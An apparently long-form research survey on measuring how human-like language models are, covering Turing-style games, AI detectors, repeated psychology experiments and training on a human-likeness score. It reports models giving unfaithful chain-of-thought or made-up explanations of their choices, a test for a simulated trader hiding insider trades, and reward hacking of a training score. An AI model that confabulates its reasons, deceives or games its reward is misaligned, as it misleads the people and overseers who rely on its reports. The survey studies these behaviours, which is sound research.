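The experiment ran 2,160 trials with nine models. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a copy of itself in 39 of 40 games but never detected GPT-5.4 imitating it in another 40. Its accuracy, the average of 97.5 and 0 per cent, was therefore 49 per cent, and GPT-5.4 passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less convincing, and Opus detected it in 22 of 40 games, for an accuracy of 76 per cent.

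When GPT-5.4 was the judge, it answered "different" in most games, whether it was judging Opus (39 of 40) or a copy of itself (32 of 39). Its accuracy was therefore only 58 per cent.

The paper proves only under special conditions that if A can imitate B, and B can imitate C, then A can imitate C. One reason for the conditions is that fooling one judge doesn't guarantee fooling another. Among the nine models, the rule held slightly less than 60 per cent of the time when imitation counted only if the judge did no better than guessing.

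Another version lets A question a copy of B before the test. In the paper's example, all copies of B know a secret password. An otherwise perfect imitator would fail the ordinary test, but could pass this one after asking the copy for the password. A machine can therefore fail because it hasn't encountered its target, even if it has the ability to imitate it. This could partly explain ChatGPT-4's trouble with rock climbers.

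Each model also received a score that averaged its success as imitator and as judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.77, and Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, scored lowest, at 0.45. The ranking matched a leading index of model ability, except that two pairs of neighbouring models were swapped. So the game measures something related to capability, at least when models play it against each other.

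The test also measures how well the judge knows a model's manner. Judges asked about style or identity in nearly nine out of ten conversations, and about subjects such as maths, science or coding in 63 per cent. When the researchers banned style and identity cues, Opus caught Qwen3 32B in 7 of 25 games, down from 24 of 25.

Questions did help a good judge. When Gemini imitated Opus, Opus was right 40 per cent of the time after one question and 90 per cent after three or more. The samples were small, but they suggest that human interrogators gained so little from asking their own questions because a follow-up helps only a judge who knows what the answer should look like.

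### Why a classifier succeeds where people fail

People in several of these experiments did little better than guess, while Pagan and colleagues' classifier was right about three times in four. There is no contradiction, because a judge's accuracy sets only a minimum on how different two kinds of text are. Let *D* be the statistical distance between human and machine text, from 0 if the two are identical to 1 if they never overlap. With equal numbers of each, the best possible judge would have an accuracy of

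½ + *D*/2

If a classifier scores 80 per cent, *D* is at least 0.6, even if a person scores 50 per cent, because the person's score shows only that they didn't find the difference.

*Inverse Turing Bench* gives machine judges the paired transcripts of Jones and Bergen's live games, so that people and machines are compared on the same models. The people who had asked the questions were right in 54.6 per cent of these pairs, while GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right in 89.4 per cent without asking any.

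GPTZero relies on how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' study made nearly the opposite inference, taking unusual word pairs as a sign of a machine. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that developers choose text-generation methods that fool readers but leave statistical oddities a machine can easily detect. People read for meaning and manner, and cannot practically add up small differences in probability over a whole conversation.

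General-purpose models judged more like people. Both did well until the witness had a persona:

| Judge | Correct without persona | Correct with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Original interrogators | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |

The persona prompt fooled most interrogators but hardly changed GPTZero's accuracy. This is because it gave the witness a believable character and a casual style while apparently leaving the underlying pattern of word choices unchanged.

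GPTZero identified ELIZA as the machine only 59 per cent of the time, whereas Opus and GPT-5.5 did so every time. GPTZero detects the output of language models, not of machines in general. The detectors are also newer than the witnesses and may have been trained on text the witnesses produced. Choosing between two transcripts is also easier than judging one alone, and GPTZero's accuracy on single conversations was 77 per cent.

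### Matching the judge to the purpose

The live games are the best guide to fraud and impersonation, because success there depends on whether the victim notices. Finished transcripts are a better guide to fake accounts on public forums, where most of the people deceived never take part in the conversation. In either case, an accurate detector does little to protect people unless someone runs it.

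Researchers who use models in place of human participants need to know more than whether a simulated reply fools readers. The reply may still be too polite or express the wrong opinion, and such errors could distort a study's results without anyone noticing. Pagan and colleagues' classifier and topic counts can reveal these errors, and the comparison of meaning can at least warn of them.

A platform that wants to remove bots also has to consider how many innocent people it would accuse. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 replies come from machines and a detector correctly classifies 80 per cent of each kind. It would flag 40 machine replies and 190 human ones, so about five out of six accusations would be false. Judging accounts works much better than judging single replies. If the detector's errors were independent, a majority vote over eleven replies from the same account would be right about 99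 per cent of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some people consistently write like a model.

Choosing the best of 20 replies made Pagan and colleagues' models harder to detect, and a developer could go further by training a model on a detector's verdicts. A platform might therefore combine a statistical detector with a model that reads the text for meaning. GPTZero remained effective against the persona and Opus recognised ELIZA, but *Inverse Turing Bench* leaves a combined judge to future work.

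## Psychology experiments repeated on models: choices and the reasons given for them

Most of the tests so far have needed a judge, whether a person or a program. The survey of physicists and philosophers of science did not, and researchers can also avoid using one by repeating experiments that psychologists have already run on people. They give a language model the same tasks and compare its answers with people's. A model that sounds perfectly human can still do badly, because researchers are comparing its choices rather than its writing style.

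People rarely all give the same answer, so a proper comparison includes how the answers are distributed. If 60 per cent of people reject an unfair offer and 40 per cent accept it, a model that rejects it every time matches the most common answer but not the 60/40 split.

### Predicting what people choose

In 2023 Aher and colleagues introduced Turing Experiments, in which a model simulates a whole sample of participants rather than a single person. The models reproduced the main findings of three well-known studies, including Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people followed orders to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. In a fourth study, participants guessed the answers to obscure factual questions. People's guesses vary widely, but the participants simulated by some of the newer models gave exactly the right answer. Such accuracy would reveal a machine,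 as perfect arithmetic would have in Turing's test.

In 2024, Mei and colleagues compared ChatGPT with tens of thousands of people, using a personality questionnaire and economic games about trust, generosity and risk. They drew one of the model's choices and one person's at random and calculated which was more typical of people. GPT-4 was hard to tell from a random person by this measure, although where it differed it tended to be more generous and cooperative. The method is lenient because a machine that always made the most typical choice would never be rated less typical than a person.

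Peng and colleagues set a harder task, asking models to act as "digital twins" by using one person's earlier answers to predict that person's new ones. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged 0.20. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people (0.20² = 0.04).

Models do much better at predicting averages. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common format and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Most of the experiments concern common-sense judgements, such as how much blame someone deserves for an accident, and many have no correct answer. The main score is R², the share of the variation in people's average answers that the model's average answers account for. The best scores were 0.59 for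 experiments in text, 0.58 for those with images and 0.43 for those with video. Comparing one half of the human participants with the other gave an estimated R² of between 0.92 and 0.95.

Poor data doesn't explain most of this gap. Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, whose answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. There is also little sign that the models differ from people because they are cleverer. Only 11 experiments reported accuracy. In those, people were right 79 per cent of the time and Gemini 73 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

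The spread of answers was harder to test, because a model asked the same question repeatedly tends to give nearly the same answer. The researchers therefore asked each model to state how people's answers would be distributed. This tests whether a model can describe the variety in human answers, but a crowd simulated with the same model would still be far too uniform.

### The same verdict for different motives

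Models can closely match people's main answer but differ on the reasons for it. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a doctor who learns of fraudulent billing. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had already rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales. Five models then did the same while playing people of similar ages and backgrounds.

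This table shows how much the average rating changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent, with the smaller human group for comparison:

| Rater | Good character | Sense of duty | Wish to help others | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | +2.55 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +3.62 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +4.95 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
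| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.93 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

Both people and models rated the doctor favourably for reporting fraud. People attributed the report to duty, and perhaps to a grudge against a colleague, while every model's answers attributed it to a wish to help. Suspicion of hostility also lowered people's opinion of the doctor's character, and this link was weaker in four of the five models. That may be partly because the models tended to give ratings near the top of the scale, which leaves less variation to measure.

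The study also shows that a high correlation can be weak evidence that a model judges as people do. Llama's average character ratings correlated with people's at 0.92, but the correlation was based on only four averages. Its ratings also missed one of the main contrasts in the story, with 4.09 for a doctor who stayed silent and 4.08 for one who went to the newspapers.

### Why people say they chose something

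Wu and Dreher's participants were explaining somebody else's behaviour. People are often no better at explaining their own, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarises the psychologists' best-known experiment, in which they laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked people to choose the best. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position. Instead, they cited nonexistent differences between the stockings.

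Suppose a shopper in this experiment chooses the rightmost pair because it is on the right. If the shopper gives that reason, the explanation is true. A shopper who knows this but praises the knit to seem discerning is lying. More probably, the shopper doesn't know that position mattered and sincerely believes the knit was finer. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means filling a gap in one's knowledge with a false account, without intending to deceive.

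It is also rationalisation, which means explaining a choice afterwards with reasons that didn't produce it. Confabulation and rationalisation overlap but aren't the same. A patient with memory loss who describes a holiday that never happened is confabulating without justifying anything. A rationalisation can also consist entirely of true statements. In an ordinary shop, the rightmost pair might really have the finest knit, which would be a good reason to buy it, but it still wouldn't be the shopper's reason.

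Petter Johansson and colleagues elicited false reasons even more directly. They asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked why they had chosen the face now in front of them. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected, sometimes in confident detail. This failure to notice is called choice blindness.

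### Swapping a model's choice

Wu repeated the swap with people and with models. The 50 human participants read pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better one, as paid workers do to produce training data for AI companies. Four times per participant, Wu then showed the rejected answer under a heading that said the participant had chosen it, and asked for reasons. Participants noticed 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

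Participants may have known more than they said. Nine who never objected during the task described the swap when questioned afterwards. Some people's written reasons also fitted their original answer rather than the one on the screen.

Wu then tested fifteen models. Each chose one of two answers and explained why, and the experimenter replied as though it had chosen the other. In an early trial, DeepSeek-V3 dismissed Response A as "unhelpful and repetitive". When the experimenter congratulated the model on preferring Response A and asked for details, it called that response "focused, clear, and relevant".

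Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement in no more than 1.5 per cent of cases, and the other six did so in 4 to 33 per cent. By this measure models are much less human-like than their fluent excuses suggest, but the comparison is unfair to people, who had to rely on memory, while a model's earlier answer is still in the text it is processing.

To make the task harder, Wu had the models give only the letter of their choice, with no reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false statement 51.7 per cent of the time, up from 1.5 per cent. Wu concludes that models detect a swap by shallow text matching rather than by monitoring themselves. This fits the results for DeepSeek-R1 and three other models, which became significantly worse at detecting swaps, but six models still caught nearly every one. Most models also gave in when the experimenter applied open social pressure, which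 is a different weakness from failing to notice a swap.

### A number that nobody picked

It makes sense to ask what a person had in mind before they explained themselves, but a model may have had nothing in mind. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives the example of a guessing game in which a user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". When the user later asks what the number was, the model answers "7".

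Suppose the user plays this game many times, with the model set to give its most likely reply at every turn except the last. The games are then identical up to the final question. If the model's last answer is drawn at random from the likely ones, it may be 7 in one game and 3 in another. Since the games were identical until then, the model can't have already chosen 7 in one and 3 in the other. The number first appears in the model's report of its earlier choice. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for researchers' mistake of treating a later report or reason as evidence of something that was there all along.

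It would also be wrong to call the answer a lie, because the model had no true number to conceal. Shkolnikov reserves the word deceit for a system that misrepresents information it has in order to mislead someone and achieve an objective. One test uses a simulated trader that may or may not have acted on inside information. If the model prefers to deny a trade it made, that could be deceit, since the denial protects its profits, but it might also be unreliable about what happened. The researcher therefore also checks whether it prefers to confess to trades it didn't make, which would gain it nothing. If the model prefers the false answer only when that answer benefits it, that is evidence of deceit.

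In experiments on two families of models, Shkolnikov found behaviour that looked deceptive but had no deceptive mechanism behind it. In other cases, what the other party knew did affect whether the model favoured a misleading answer. A false reason from a model can therefore be innocent or deceptive, and its wording alone doesn't show which.

### Essays about Vladimir Putin

People also rationalise by changing their opinions to fit what they have done. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, holds that a conflict between belief and behaviour is uncomfortable, and that people often relieve it by adjusting the belief. In the usual experiment, a researcher gets participants to write an essay against their own view, and afterwards they tend to agree with the essay more than before. The shift is larger, or only appears, when they feel that they chose to write it, because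 someone who wrote it on a boss's orders already has an explanation for doing so.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried this on GPT-4o. In each of the 150 separate chats in their first study, the model wrote a positive or negative essay about the Russian president Vladimir Putin or, for comparison, one about the normal distribution. The researchers then told it that the next task was unrelated and that it should give its true perceptions rather than base its answers on the essay. It rated Putin on four seven-point scales, covering his leadership, impact on Russia, economic record and vision.

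The essays had a large effect anyway. The four ratings combined were, on average, 1.04 standard deviations above the overall average after a positive essay, 1.03 below it after a negative one and almost exactly equal to it after the essay on statistics.

This could happen without anything resembling dissonance. Praise for Putin earlier in a chat makes more praise a likely continuation. Lehr and colleagues therefore ran a second study of 900 chats and varied whether the model had a choice. In half of the chats they simply ordered it to write the essay. In the other half they said that it could choose freely between a positive and a negative essay, but that they already had plenty of one kind and the other would be more useful. The average ratings, again in standard deviations, were:

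| Essay | Under orders | With a "free choice" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative about Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the positive and negative conditions was 1.76 (0.85 + 0.91) when the model had no choice and 2.32 (1.24 + 1.08) when it had one, about a third larger. The difference was statistically significant in both directions once the researchers allowed for the control essays. They also had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the quality and tone of all 600 essays about Putin, and found that better or more enthusiastic writing didn't account for the effect.

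Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write a positive essay about him than after choosing to write a negative one, and his impact on Russia 2 points higher. The researchers confirmed the result with essays on Xi Jinping of China and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi of Egypt. One of them, Mahzarin Banaji, said a machine "should not care" whether it acted freely or under instruction, "but GPT did".

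Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of the human sense of self, but deny that it is conscious or feels dissonance. They also call the effects enormous by human standards, which is a little misleading. The usual measure of effect size divides the shift by the spread of the answers, and repeated runs of one model probably vary less than different people do. A change of 1.5 points on a seven-point scale is still large for one short essay.

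The model's behaviour only partly matches people's. The gap between the two essays was still about three quarters as large (1.76 ÷ 2.32 = 0.76) when the model had no choice about which one to write, a condition in which people's views usually shift little. Lehr and colleagues accept that the earlier text may be influencing later answers through a separate mechanism, so their case for something like a self depends on the remaining quarter.

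### Whether it matters who wrote the essay

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reran the first study, but in some conversations the user supplied the essay instead of the model writing it. The ratings shifted towards the essay's position in both cases, and still did when the researchers put the entire exchange into a single message, with labels for who had supposedly written what. A person who only read somebody else's essay would have no behaviour of their own to justify, so this is good evidence that most of the shift isn't due to dissonance.

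Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study, in which the instructions never varied, so their results don't explain the effect of choice. They answer the second study with a more general argument that everything a model does depends on the text in front of it, and that small changes in wording or layout can alter its output dramatically. Offering a choice might be one more such change, and they see no reason to invoke a self to explain its effect.

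Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as a person. They point out that they claimed only that it mimics dissonance, and they present new data that they say invalidate their critics' evidence. Their own wording was partly responsible for the criticism. The title of their January 2025 preprint used "cognitive consistency", a broad term for the tendency to bring attitudes into line with behaviour, which they changed to "cognitive dissonance" for the published version.

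An experiment on a different bias suggests that a model's response to a text can depend on who it is told wrote it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that models stick to their own first answers more than they should. When the researchers told the models that the first answer had come from another model, the bias almost disappeared. This is evidence against the claim that a model must treat all text alike, whoever wrote it. It doesn't establish that a model has a self, though, because the statement about who gave the answer is also part of the text, and a model may have learnt from human writing that people defend their own answers.

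The two explanations of the choice effect make different predictions. If the effect comes from some habit of justifying one's own acts, it should persist across many rewordings of the offer and disappear when the user writes the essay. If it is an accident of phrasing, it should appear with some wordings and not others. No one appears to have published a test of these predictions, or a repeat of the essay study on a model newer than GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so it's an open question whether current models behave this way.

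### Marking the reasons themselves

Other researchers have scored models' justifications directly. In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) gave three models about 200 scenarios designed to produce conflicting commitments. A fourth model marked the replies on several scales, including one from 0 to 3 for "rationalization complexity". Kundu and Goswami report that the models contradicted themselves but softened the contradictions with extensive rationalisation.

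Nuanced justifications score high on the scale, whether or not they are true. A model that accurately described a complicated reason for its answer could score 3, and one that made up a simple excuse could score 1. Kundu and Goswami measured something closer to how elaborately the models justify themselves, which isn't rationalisation in the sense used here.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied the kinds of reasons models give. They presented 13 models with six moral dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife. Models acting as judges then sorted more than 600 replies into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. These range from fear of punishment, through respect for rules and social order, to abstract universal principles.

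About half of adults reason about moral questions mainly at stage 4, which centres on law and order, and about 20 per cent at stages 5 and 6, the highest two. Among the models' replies, 10 per cent were at stage 4 and 86 per cent at stages 5 and 6. Small models reasoned at the highest stages almost as often as large ones, and asking models to think step by step made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to talk like moral philosophers without the development that normally leads people to talk that way.

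This is a clear failure to resemble humans, which is surprising for systems that learnt from human writing. It is harder to establish that the models' reasons are hollow. Kasat and colleagues point to models that gave high-minded reasons for choices typical of a lower stage, especially gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. But Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, not their decisions, because a person at any stage can argue for or against stealing the drug. A choice that looks like stage 4 may therefore be consistent with a stage 6 argument. Kasat and colleagues also treat the models' similar scores across all six dilemmas as a sign that no reasoning took place, although a person with firm principles might score similarly on all six.

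### Moral Turing tests

In a moral Turing test, people compare moral judgments or reasons from a machine with those from a person. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) traces the idea to Allen and colleagues in 2000. The machine would count as morally competent if people could not tell its judgments from a person's.

Aharoni and colleagues ran a modified version in 2024 with about 300 American adults. Participants first rated moral explanations without knowing that some came from GPT-4. They rated GPT-4's explanations as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than the human ones. The researchers then told them that a computer had written some of the explanations and asked which ones. Participants did better than chance, possibly because GPT-4's explanations were too good. Kasat and colleagues cite another experiment from that year, in which Garcia and colleagues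 also found that people preferred models' moral judgments and were only slightly better than chance at identifying them.

These results fit the Kohlberg scores well. If models argue from universal principles far more often than people do, readers may admire the arguments but also notice that ordinary people don't talk that way, so a model could pass a Turing-style test more easily by giving worse reasons.

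A moral Turing test can't detect rationalisation because the judges see only the finished explanation. They would give the same rating to a reason that produced the verdict and to one that the writer thought of afterwards. This applies to the human explanations as much as to GPT-4's. To find out whether a reason produced the verdict, a researcher has to interfere with the choice.

### Changing a cue and reading the explanation

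Many models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Since the reasoning comes first, it might seem safe from the problem of the secret number. Researchers call it faithful if it correctly describes what led to the answer, and they usually check this with a hidden cue:

1. They ask the model a question and note its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a line saying that the answer is C.
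3. If the answer changes to C, they read the written reasoning to see whether it mentions the hint.

The score is

admission rate = answers that switched to the hint and mentioned it ÷ all answers that switched to the hint

Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so some answers would have changed even without the hint. A careful experimenter therefore also repeats the question without a hint and allows for those changes.

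*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may differ. In an earlier experiment by Turpin and colleagues, the worked examples in the prompt always had the correct answer in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often gave wrong answers because they followed this pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. They wrote detailed arguments for their answers that never mentioned the pattern. This closely resembles the stocking experiment, in which the unmentioned cause was also position.

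A model may be swayed by a hint it doesn't mention and still do some of its work in the written reasoning, so its account can be incomplete without being wholly false. Barez and colleagues cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that tests using hints can overstate unfaithfulness. Researchers can therefore also test the reasoning by altering it. If they replace a step with its opposite and the answer stays the same, that step wasn't needed. Sometimes an unneeded step is visible without any alteration. For example, a model might miscalculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next line without comment.

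Researchers can also look at the calculations inside a model. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4. Its written working led to 4, but tracing the internal steps showed that it had started from 4 and made up an intermediate value to fit. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined a rough estimate of the total with something like a table of remembered sums, but when asked how it had done this, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

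A model's explanation can be wrong about the world as well as about the model itself. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had models adjust the settings of a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a machine. Their changes worked more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. When they adjusted the settings for training a machine-learning system, where the effects are easier to observe, their explanations were right more often than their changes worked, by 30 points. The 61-point swing between the tasks has a confidence interval from 33 to 91, so its size is very uncertain. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks, so a reader couldn't have used their coherence to tell which ones to believe.

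Some researchers still rely on the reasons models give. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 recent papers about chain-of-thought reasoning by what they claimed. In about 22 per cent, the main method or a safety argument depended on the written reasoning being a true account of how the model reached its answer.

### Good imitation and bad testimony

A human-likeness benchmark ought to reward some false explanations. If a researcher repeats the stocking experiment with a model playing the shoppers, the simulated shoppers should choose the rightmost pair nearly four times as often as the leftmost, then give the knit as their reason, to match the original results. A simulated shopper who said "I took it because it was on the right" would be correct but would imitate people poorly, so a researcher using the model to plan an experiment on people would want the false reason.

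A model's false explanation of its behaviour should count as human-like only where people would rationalise too. Any fluent model can produce plausible excuses, so plausibility is a very weak test. A better benchmark would vary the conditions that make people rationalise more or less and check whether the model's rationalising changes in the same way. GPT-4o would get partial credit, since its ratings shifted more when it had a choice but also shifted a great deal when it had none. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds deserves less credit. It describes carrying the one, as people's explanations do, but people who give that explanation usually did carry the one, whereas the model used a different method.

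A model that confabulates on an honesty benchmark isn't necessarily lying. It may have no better access to the causes of its choices than the shoppers in the stocking experiment had to theirs, and nobody would call them dishonest. But its explanation can still mislead people who rely on it. If a model recommends turning down a loan because of the applicant's postcode and then gives the applicant's income as the reason, the applicant will try to fix the wrong thing, whether or not the model had any record of the real cause.

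A model can also say that it doesn't know why it gave an answer. A fair honesty benchmark would accept either this or a true account of the cause, and would fail only a confident reason that turns out to be false. Most people don't meet this standard. But researchers can rerun a model with one cue changed as often as they like, which they can't do with a person, so it is practical to hold models to it.

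The same sentence can therefore pass the human-likeness benchmark and fail the honesty benchmark. The result depends partly on whose reasons the model is supposed to be giving. When a researcher asks a model to play a shopper, it says what the shopper would say, and the researcher isn't misled. If the model explains its own recommendation to a customer in the same way, it misleads the customer. Researchers should use the honesty benchmark when the model speaks for itself and the human-likeness benchmark when it plays a part.

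It may be harder in training to keep human-like explanations in role-play separate from true explanations of the model's own decisions. A developer who rewards a model for explaining choices with simple personal reasons, as people do, cannot be sure the model will do this only in role-play. The developer should at least report separate scores for the two kinds of explanation, because an average could rise while the model's explanations of its own decisions became less true.

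## Training models to be taken for human

Jones and Bergen used a prompt to make their models seem human, without changing the models themselves. A developer can also use the verdict of a Turing test as a training signal, by scoring a model's replies for human-likeness and adjusting its parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Four projects have tried this or something similar since December 2025. All of them raised the score, but in some runs the text became strange or the answers got worse while the score was still rising.

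### What training does to a score

Suppose a judge's score *S* measures how human a reply really is, *Q*, with some error, *E*:

*S* = *Q* + *E*

The error (*E*) covers anything that sways the judge without making the reply more like a person's, such as a well-placed typo. If a developer generates many replies and keeps those with the highest scores, the chosen replies will tend to be more human-like than average, but their errors will also tend to be in their favour. If human-likeness (*Q*) and *E* are independent and have the same distribution, on average only half of the extra score comes from greater human-likeness.

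That is a tolerable loss, because the selected replies are still better than the rest. Training is riskier because it changes the model that writes the replies and repeats the selection thousands of times. A trick that reliably raises *E* can then spread until nearly every reply uses it, while *Q* stays the same or falls. Before training, the score may have matched quality well, but only on text in which the trick was rare.

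Reward hacking means raising a training score without gaining the quality the score was meant to measure. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. A model can do this without intending to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scores well, regardless of why.

A model can exploit errors in how its answers are judged more easily when it is trained to seem human than when it is trained in arithmetic, where a program can check the answer. Only a judge can decide whether a reply seems human, and Jakesch and colleagues found that judges share mistaken ideas about how people write, which a machine can exploit.

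### Turning transcripts into a score

In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) built their score from the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games. They dropped games in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words, which left 557, each with one human and one machine witness. The interrogators had given reasons for their verdicts, but these were often wrong, so the researchers asked GPT-5 to judge the same pairs. It picked the human 65 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the interrogators. For each pair it also wrote a few general statements about what had made the human seem human, 2,735 in all. A clustering program sorted these into 53 groups, which a language model merged into 32 traits.

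GPT-5 then read each conversation separately and rated the witness from 1 to 5 on every trait. The last step was a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that finds the weights that best separate two groups, in this case people and machines. With all 32 traits it classified 77.5 per cent of conversations correctly, tested on conversations that it had not used to set the weights. Keeping only the 16 traits with the largest weights lowered this to 77.1 per cent, so the researchers used those. The final score is

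score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*a*₁₆ − 2.662

where each *a* is a rating and each *w* is the weight of that trait. The estimated probability that the witness is human is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), so a score of 0 means 50 per cent. These are ten of the weights:

| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief and casual, without over-explaining | 1.3736 |
| Small typos and informal grammar | 0.7079 |
| Lower-case texting style | 0.4703 |
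| Simple personal reasons for choices | 0.3429 |
| Some impatience, ending the chat quickly | 0.2563 |
| Casual slang and abbreviations | −0.2189 |
| Casual, playful humour | −0.3120 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.4266 |
| Niche cultural references | −0.5006 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.7266 |

If a witness's rating for being brief and casual rises from 2 to 4 and nothing else changes, the score rises by 2 × 1.3736, or about 2.75. That multiplies the odds of being human by e^2.75, or nearly 16, so a probability of 50 per cent would rise to 94 per cent.

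The regression is fitted to whether each witness was actually human or a machine, so it avoids the interrogators' mistakes, all of which a score based on their votes would have absorbed. But it can use only traits that GPT-5 proposed and could rate, and it describes only these particular people and machines.

### Rewarding less natural phrasing

GPT-5 proposed all 16 traits as signs of a human, yet nine received negative weights. The most negative weight is for "natural, idiomatic phrasing". Raising that rating from 2 to 4 lowers the score by 1.45.

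Each weight describes the effect of one trait when the other 15 stay the same, so the negative weight for idiomatic writing doesn't mean that people write less naturally than machines. Brief, casual messages with typos are usually idiomatic too, but a witness already gains points for their brevity and typos. Among witnesses who were equal in those respects, the more idiomatic one was more likely to be the machine. This may be because many of the machines had instructions to play a young person who uses slang, and overdid it. That would also explain the negative weights for slang, humour and cultural references.

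Negative weights do no harm when the score is only used to sort old transcripts, but when it is used as a reward, a model gains by scoring lower on the traits that carry them. A model whose phrasing score drops from 4 to 2 gains 1.45 points, more than half of what it would gain from becoming brief. The highest possible score would go to a curt, humourless writer who misspells words, never asks a question back and seldom gives a direct answer about themselves. Hasan and colleagues accept that the negative weights make individual traits harder to interpret, and suggest that future versions could constrain them.

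The score was also tested on 146 conversations between doctors and patients, half with a human patient and half with GPT-3.5 as the patient. If one human and one machine conversation are drawn at random, the human one has the higher score about 91 per cent of the time. This is a good result because the subject and style differed from those of the conversations used to develop the score, although GPT-3.5 was an old model and fairly easy to tell from a human. The absolute scores were much less accurate. Real patients averaged −1.66, which the formula converts to a 16 per cent chance of being human. The score therefore can't be used to judge whether a single medical conversation is human, but it can rank such conversations, and HAL's training needs only the ranking.

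### From the score to a trained model

For training, the researchers invented 1,800 patients, each with a biography, an illness and a reason for seeing a doctor. Eight language models took turns writing whole consultations, seven for each patient, and GPT-5 scored all 12,600. The researchers then paired consultations for the same patient and kept only the pairs whose scores differed clearly. In each of the resulting 7,175 pairs, the consultation with the higher score was the "chosen" one, *c*, and the other was the "rejected" one, *r*.

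They trained on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which needs no judge during training itself. Let *π*(*c*) be the probability that the model being trained gives to the chosen text, and *π*₀(*c*) the probability that it gave before training. The method adjusts the model to increase

log [*π*(*c*) / *π*₀(*c*)] − log [*π*(*r*) / *π*₀(*r*)]

Training makes the chosen text more likely relative to the rejected one, and the comparison with *π*₀ discourages unnecessary drift from that model. Once a pair is in the set, neither the size of the score gap nor the reason for it affects training, so a consultation chosen for its typos counts as much as one chosen for responding well to the doctor.

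All seven models trained this way scored higher afterwards, and larger models gained no more than smaller ones. Qwen2.5-14B, which the researchers later tested with people, changed most in brevity. Its ratings also varied less on several traits, including follow-up questions and direct answers about itself, which suggests that the simulated patients had become more alike. Real patients differ, so this similarity makes the model less human-like as a simulator of many people, but it can't be detected by scoring one conversation at a time.

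### Did people notice?

In the human evaluation, 69 participants played a doctor and chatted side by side with two simulated patients that had the same persona but ran on different models. Participants chose the more human patient, answering "certainly", "likely" or "tie". A "likely" counted as three quarters of a win and a tie as half. Over 326 comparisons, the HAL-trained model had a win rate of 61.8 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent for the same model before training and 34.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini.

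These win rates don't mean the same thing as those in a three-party test, because no real person took part. The trained model seemed more human than two other chatbots, but nobody knows how it would do against a human patient.

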